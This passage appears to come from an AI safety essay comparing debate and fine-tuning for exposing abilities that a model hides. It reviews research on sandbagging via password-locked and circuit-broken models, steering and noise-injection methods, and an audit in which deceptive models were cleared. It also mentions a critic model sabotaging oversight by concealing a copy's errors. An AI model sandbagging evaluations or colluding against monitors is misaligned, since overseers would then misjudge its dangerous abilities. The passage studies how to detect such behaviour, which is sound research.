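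Harmless stand-in tasks are the most promising remedy, because they let the judge see a result without creating a weapon or a recipe for one. Hong and colleagues used them throughout their laboratory trial, but they left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some tasks, and did not ask participants to combine the steps into one continuous project. They warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. Bob can say that the real task is harder, and Alice can say that a determined attacker would have longer than the trial's eight weeks.

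Stand-ins may work better for testing the debaters than for testing the dangerous ability itself. A developer could take harmless laboratory procedures known to work, plant one error in half of them, and ask Bob to find the errors. The judge would know the right answers, and the transcripts would be safe to publish. If Bob found 45 of 50 errors and rarely objected to the sound procedures, the judge would have some reason to take his objections seriously in a restricted debate. He might still do worse on dangerous procedures, especially if his developer had removed information about them from his training data.

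Even a laboratory result would need interpreting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the actual results and one another's forecasts. This supports running such trials, although people can converge on a wrong answer.

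Laboratory checks may become faster. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells, and people still had to prepare materials and deal with some breakdowns. A judge could eventually use a laboratory like this to test a harmless version of a disputed step within days. But if novices could use one too, Bob could no longer rely on their lack of laboratory experience.

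## Debate compared with fine-tuning the model to reveal its abilities

A developer who suspects that a model is hiding an ability can train the model further on the task and test it again, rather than wait for a debater to expose the ability. If the score rises sharply, that mostly settles whether the model can do the task. If it doesn't, the developer needs to know how often this kind of training fails to reveal an ability the model has.

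### From examples to a score

In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator collects demonstrations, which are examples of the task done well. Training adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. The evaluator then scores the updated model on new tasks. If nobody can write good demonstrations but someone can recognise a good answer, the evaluator can use reinforcement learning, with a grader's scores for the model's attempts as the reward.

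If fine-tuning raises the model's score from 5% to 60%, anyone with the resources to repeat that training can get at least 60% from the model. As with any other test, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability, since better demonstrations might raise it further.

Researchers measure how much such training misses by using password-locked models, which have abilities that the researchers already know about. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained a strong model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do. The researchers then try to get the same performance without the password, and measure the recovery:

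recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 80% with the password and 65% after elicitation, the recovery is 75%.

In 2024 experiments, training on a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing a program. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a whole program. Training on one subject often restored performance on others too, even when each subject had its own password.

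The method did worse when the demonstrations were poor. Training on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models' scores above Llama 7B's own, but often left them far below their scores with the password. Reinforcement learning also needed a model that already got some answers right. Models that imitated a very weak model at competition mathematics rarely produced a correct solution, so there was almost nothing to reward. Both problems should get worse as models overtake people, whose demonstrations will then be poor by comparison.

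Greenblatt and colleagues also trained some very small models with the lock from the beginning, and these took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked after training. A lock added at the end of training may therefore be easier to undo than one that develops along with the ability. More recently, Jang and colleagues found that models could be trained to keep an ability hidden during reinforcement learning meant to elicit it, although supervised fine-tuning on examples quickly recovered the ability.

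*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, compared several methods of bringing out hidden abilities in password-locked models. It also tested a harder kind of lock called circuit-breaking, which retrains a model so that several of its layers disrupt its normal internal activity whenever the password is missing. The paper found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, but activation steering, which adds a fixed signal to the model's internal activity, could not. Only fine-tuning worked for writing code.

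### Acting on the model's internals

The verdict on steering lasted about a year and a half. In August 2026, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, reported a version that works on password-locked models. They record a model's internal activity on the same questions with and without the password. The average difference gives a direction, *v*, that runs from withholding an answer to giving it. While the model is running without the password, they replace its internal state *h*, at a few chosen layers, with

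h − (h·v)v + t*v

The middle term removes the existing amount of *v*, and the last adds *t**, the amount found when the model answers honestly. On eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this edit recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance, about the same as fine-tuning, without changing any weights. Two to five pairs of recordings were enough to find the direction. In the model examined most closely, the score stayed low until the edit had moved the state about 60% of the way to the honest value, and then jumped, which would explain why smaller nudges had failed.

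A direction found using primary-school science questions also brought out hidden knowledge of hazardous biology, so an evaluator might not need dangerous examples. But a direction taken from a model that had only been told to underperform recovered almost nothing from a model fine-tuned to hide its abilities. Evaluators therefore need examples of honest behaviour from a model that hides its abilities in the same way, and a model that conceals an ability of its own accord may never provide any. When Le and colleagues tried to do this without the password, recovery fell to about 28%.

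Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, propose an explanation of where such an edit works. In their explanation, early layers encode an intention to underperform in the model's internal state, and a later layer uses it to determine the answer. An edit made too early is overwritten, and one made too late comes after the answer is determined. A single edit at the right layer succeeded in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. On circuit-broken models, it failed at every layer, but replaying a stored internal trace of the password restored them. The exact wording of the password mattered surprisingly little, but an evaluator would still need a working password to record the trace.

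In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) mapped which attention heads, the components that move information between different parts of a text, tend to vary together. They found that groups of heads became less connected when a model was underperforming. Switching off the heads that lost the most connections recovered some of the hidden performance. When the model was answering honestly, switching them off lowered its performance by at most 1.25 percentage points. The researchers then trained small adjustments to those heads alone.

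Both teams tested their methods on the models that Hofstätter's team had released. On three password-locked ones, Le and colleagues recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the hidden performance. On a circuit-broken one, recovery looked like 89% if they counted only the answer letter, but much of the model's text was incoherent, and coherent answers accounted for just 35%. Niyigaba and colleagues give accuracy instead of recovery, for two versions of the model Mistral under each kind of lock:

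| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Training the selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

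No method worked best in every case, and on the password-locked models fine-tuning did much worse than putting five examples in the prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier successes. One possible reason is that the demonstrations came from MMLU, while the locks concerned hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs. When the team told another model, Qwen3-32B, to underperform on science questions, full fine-tuning brought it to an average of 77% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 32 points. A developer who tried only once could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

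The noise test in the last row is easy to run and needs no demonstrations. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned that random changes to a model's weights should normally make it perform worse, but might improve a sandbagging model by disrupting whatever makes it underperform. In one experiment, Mistral Large was given a note implying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics, and it underperformed without being told to. Noise raised its score by about half. But Le and colleagues found that noise recovered at most 3% of the gap on the newer password-locked models, so a negative result is only weak evidence that a model isn't sandbagging.

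### An audit that included innocent models

All these experiments start with a model known to be hiding something, but a developer usually doesn't know whether a model is. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), in which one team prepared five models and a second team, not told which were underperforming, had to work it out. Two models, Cedar and Oak, were underperforming. Cedar imitated a weaker model on almost every kind of task. Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises, and its "password" was an indentation of two spaces instead of four in the description of its tools. The other three were harmless, but two of them had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or drifting into Greek.

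At first the auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internals, but could not train them. After 160 person-hours they had classified one model out of five correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". One of the harmless models, Yew, was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so it performed worse than the auditors expected for its size.

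They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single demonstration of a task was enough to bring out all of Cedar's hidden abilities, and they correctly changed their minds about it. The same would have worked on Oak, but they ran out of time before training it on capture-the-flag exercises. Training it on other tasks didn't affect its performance on those exercises, so they cleared Oak, which they had rightly suspected in the first round. Their final score was two out of five.

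Training also improved models that were not hiding abilities. One of the harmless models gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and a model that the auditors knew to be honest gained 10 points on a reasoning test. At noughts and crosses, most of the models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could win by copying the game it had seen.

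Taylor and colleagues concluded that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect, and they advise developers to train for the best score without first checking whether a model is holding back. This advice suits a debate about abilities, because Alice only has to show what the model can do. If training raises a harmless model's score by 10 points, she can quote the higher score, even though the rise would be a false alarm for someone looking for deceit.

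### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Giving Oak its password raised its score on the capture-the-flag exercises by 13 percentage points, but training it on one demonstration raised the score by 35. At least 22 of those 35 points came from something other than undoing the lock. The model may have learned something new, or the demonstration may have brought out skills that even the password did not.

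Whether fine-tuning taught the model an ability or uncovered one it already had matters a good deal if people will be able to use the model only through prompts. They couldn't use an ability that the training taught, but a clever prompt might bring out one that it merely uncovered. The difference doesn't matter if the developer plans to publish the weights, since anyone could then repeat the training.

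Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define elicitation as training that makes behaviour more frequent when the model could already produce it within a limited number of attempts, and creation as training that brings new behaviour within that limit. An improved score does not show which has happened, but sampling the original model many times can help. If it already succeeds about once in 500 attempts, 3,000 attempts will almost certainly include a success, and the training only made that success more common. If all 3,000 fail, the training may have created the ability, though a sandbagging model would also fail all 3,000.

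Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, look at the training itself. They ask how much information a model has to absorb from the examples before it becomes good at the task. Let ℓ<sub>i</sub> be the number of bits by which the answer to example *i* surprises the model just before it trains on that example, and let *L* be the finished model's average surprise at new answers. The information absorbed is

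EDL = Σ<sub>i</sub> (ℓ<sub>i</sub> − L)

Two models can have identical scores before and after training even if one had the knowledge all along and the other had to learn it. Suppose both start by guessing at four-option questions, which means 2 bits of surprise per answer, and both end at 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. The model that already had the knowledge might reach 0.1 bits after five examples and absorb about 10 bits in total. The model that had to learn the subject would absorb about 950 bits if it improved steadily throughout.

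A low figure is still only a hint because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, one example can teach a model a lot if the underlying rule is simple. In the noughts-and-crosses result, one example taught a model something it didn't know. Giving a weaker model the same training is a useful check here too.

### Where each method is stronger

None of these experiments pitted fine-tuning against debate on the same models, so a comparison has to rest partly on argument.

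| | Fine-tuning | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence it produces | A score on fresh tasks | Arguments, plus the results of any tests the judge orders |
| Access to the weights | Necessary, directly or through the developer | Unnecessary for an outside debate, but necessary for training copies of the model to debate |
| What people must supply | Good demonstrations or a reliable grader | A judge who can settle the last disputed point |
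| Cost | Low for each task once demonstrations exist | Low for a single debate, high for training the debaters |
| When the model conceals | Often works on simple locks, but may fail on harder ones | Works if a debater has both the knowledge and a reason to reveal it |
| When the model exceeds its assessors | Demonstrations may be worse than what the model can do | Debaters can narrow the dispute, but the judge may still misjudge it |
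| Revealing or teaching | May do either | Outside debaters leave the model unchanged, while training its copies to win may teach them the skill |

When good demonstrations exist, evaluators should try fine-tuning before debate. Fine-tuning doesn't require an opponent, an assumption about honest debaters or a judgement about who sounds more convincing, and if the model succeeds at the task, that can show it has the ability. If the demonstrations are poor, evaluators can use reinforcement learning instead for most software tasks, because a program can check the answers.

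Fine-tuning's advantage shrinks as the task gets harder to demonstrate. Taylor and colleagues note that nobody may be able to write a good example answer for open-ended work such as research, and that demonstrations from one model can disrupt another model's way of reasoning. A developer who can neither demonstrate nor grade a task can only hope that training on other tasks will carry over, which it didn't with Oak. Debate was designed for such work. A judge who can't grade a whole laboratory plan may still recognise a bad step that a debater points out.

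Concealment is a problem for both debate and fine-tuning, for different reasons. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't need the model's cooperation, because it trains the model to imitate demonstrations of the behaviour. Reinforcement learning and self-debate work only if the model does something worth rewarding. So if somebody can write a few good demonstrations, training on them is more likely to expose a model that persistently sandbags than having it debate a copy of itself.

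### Using the two together

A debate would most naturally be about whether the elicitation was good enough. The usual argument that a model lacks an ability assumes that fine-tuning reliably brings that ability out, and evaluators often assert this without defending it. Bob would have to submit the demonstrations, the number of training runs and the results of each. Alice would look for a gap, such as demonstrations that cover the wrong task, and the judge could order the missing run. In the Institute's audit, an opponent who insisted on one capture-the-flag demonstration could have saved the auditors from clearing Oak. But the auditors lacked time more than ideas, so the objection would have helped only if they had dropped something less useful to make room for the demonstration.

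Debate could also act as the grader for reinforcement learning. The strong model writes plans, two debaters argue over each one, and the judge's verdict becomes the reward. As with the training of solvers, even a poor judge might be good enough. Suppose it again approves 30% of good plans and 10% of bad ones, and only one plan in 1,000 works at the start. If the model learns to imitate the approved plans, the odds of a working plan are multiplied by the ratio of the two approval rates:

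new odds = old odds × (30% / 10%)

The odds that a plan works triple in each round, and after seven rounds about 69% of the plans would work. This requires enough attempts in the early rounds to produce some working plans, and a judge that continues to prefer good plans throughout training. The second condition fails if solvers learn to fool the judge, as they did in the experiments at Google DeepMind. Training would then produce a model that writes very persuasive plans, leading to a false verdict of "can".

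The critic in this arrangement should not be a copy of the model under test. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a misaligned model could sabotage this kind of oversight by systematically failing to mention errors in a copy's work. If the critic did not point out the flaws in deliberately bad plans, the judge would reward those plans, and training would teach the model to keep writing them.

The judge can also use fine-tuning to check a debater's claims. Suppose Alice says that the model could learn to attack a certain database from ten published examples. The judge can have someone run the training and test the result. Alice should choose the examples, since Bob has no reason to pick good ones. But if Alice is a strong model, she could write the solution into the examples. The test should therefore use databases that the examples don't cover, and a weaker model should get the same training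 for comparison.

### When fine-tuning finds nothing

A developer wants to know whether its new model can take control of a certain kind of industrial equipment. The judge thinks there is a 20% chance that it can, and the developer will add safeguards unless the judge's estimate falls below 2%. The security staff write 40 demonstrations using older equipment and fine-tune the model on them. The model then makes 300 fresh attempts at the current kind and fails every time.

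Bob says the question is settled because, after 300 straight failures, the trained model's success rate is very probably below 1%. Alice accepts the figure but says it describes only one trained version of the model, and that the training may have failed to bring out the ability. She first objects that the demonstrations used the wrong equipment, and that a model hiding only this skill might not respond to them. The staff write one demonstration that uses the current equipment and repeat the training five times, in case a single run was unlucky, but the model still fails.

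Bob now has to show that the training would have found the ability. The developer hides harmless abilities in 40 copies of the model using password locks, and the same procedure brings out 36 of them. If a real hidden ability would be equally easy to find, the chance that the model has it is down to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

Alice replies that password locks are easy to undo by training. She asks for a test on ten circuit-broken copies, and training recovers only two of the ten hidden abilities. The judge estimates a one in four chance that a real hidden ability would be this hard to recover. The procedure would then miss 27.5% of hidden abilities overall, and the probability that the model has the hidden ability rises back to 6.4%.

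Bob would like to edit the model's internal activity, but nobody has a recording of it doing this task honestly. He asks for reinforcement learning instead, since a program can check whether an attack worked. On the test copies that supervised fine-tuning had missed, reinforcement learning finds 80% of the abilities behind easy locks and 20% of those behind hard ones. It finds nothing in the real model. If Bob averaged the two rates, he could say that reinforcement learning catches 65% of hidden abilities, which would lower the probability to 2.3%. Alice points out that this average is misleading, because the abilities that supervised fine-tuning missed are mostly behind hard locks, and reinforcement learning usually misses those too. The correct probability is 4.2%.

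The developer should add the safeguards, although three rounds of training have turned up no sign of the ability. Almost all the remaining doubt is about hard concealment. If the judge put the chance of that at one in twenty instead of one in four, the same results would leave a 1.3% probability that the model has the ability, and Bob would win. More fine-tuning of the same sort would barely change the answer. The debaters would do better to argue about whether anything would have led this model to hide the skill, such as being penalised in training for showing one, or to look for a method that works on the eight circuit-broken copies that did not reveal the skill the first time.
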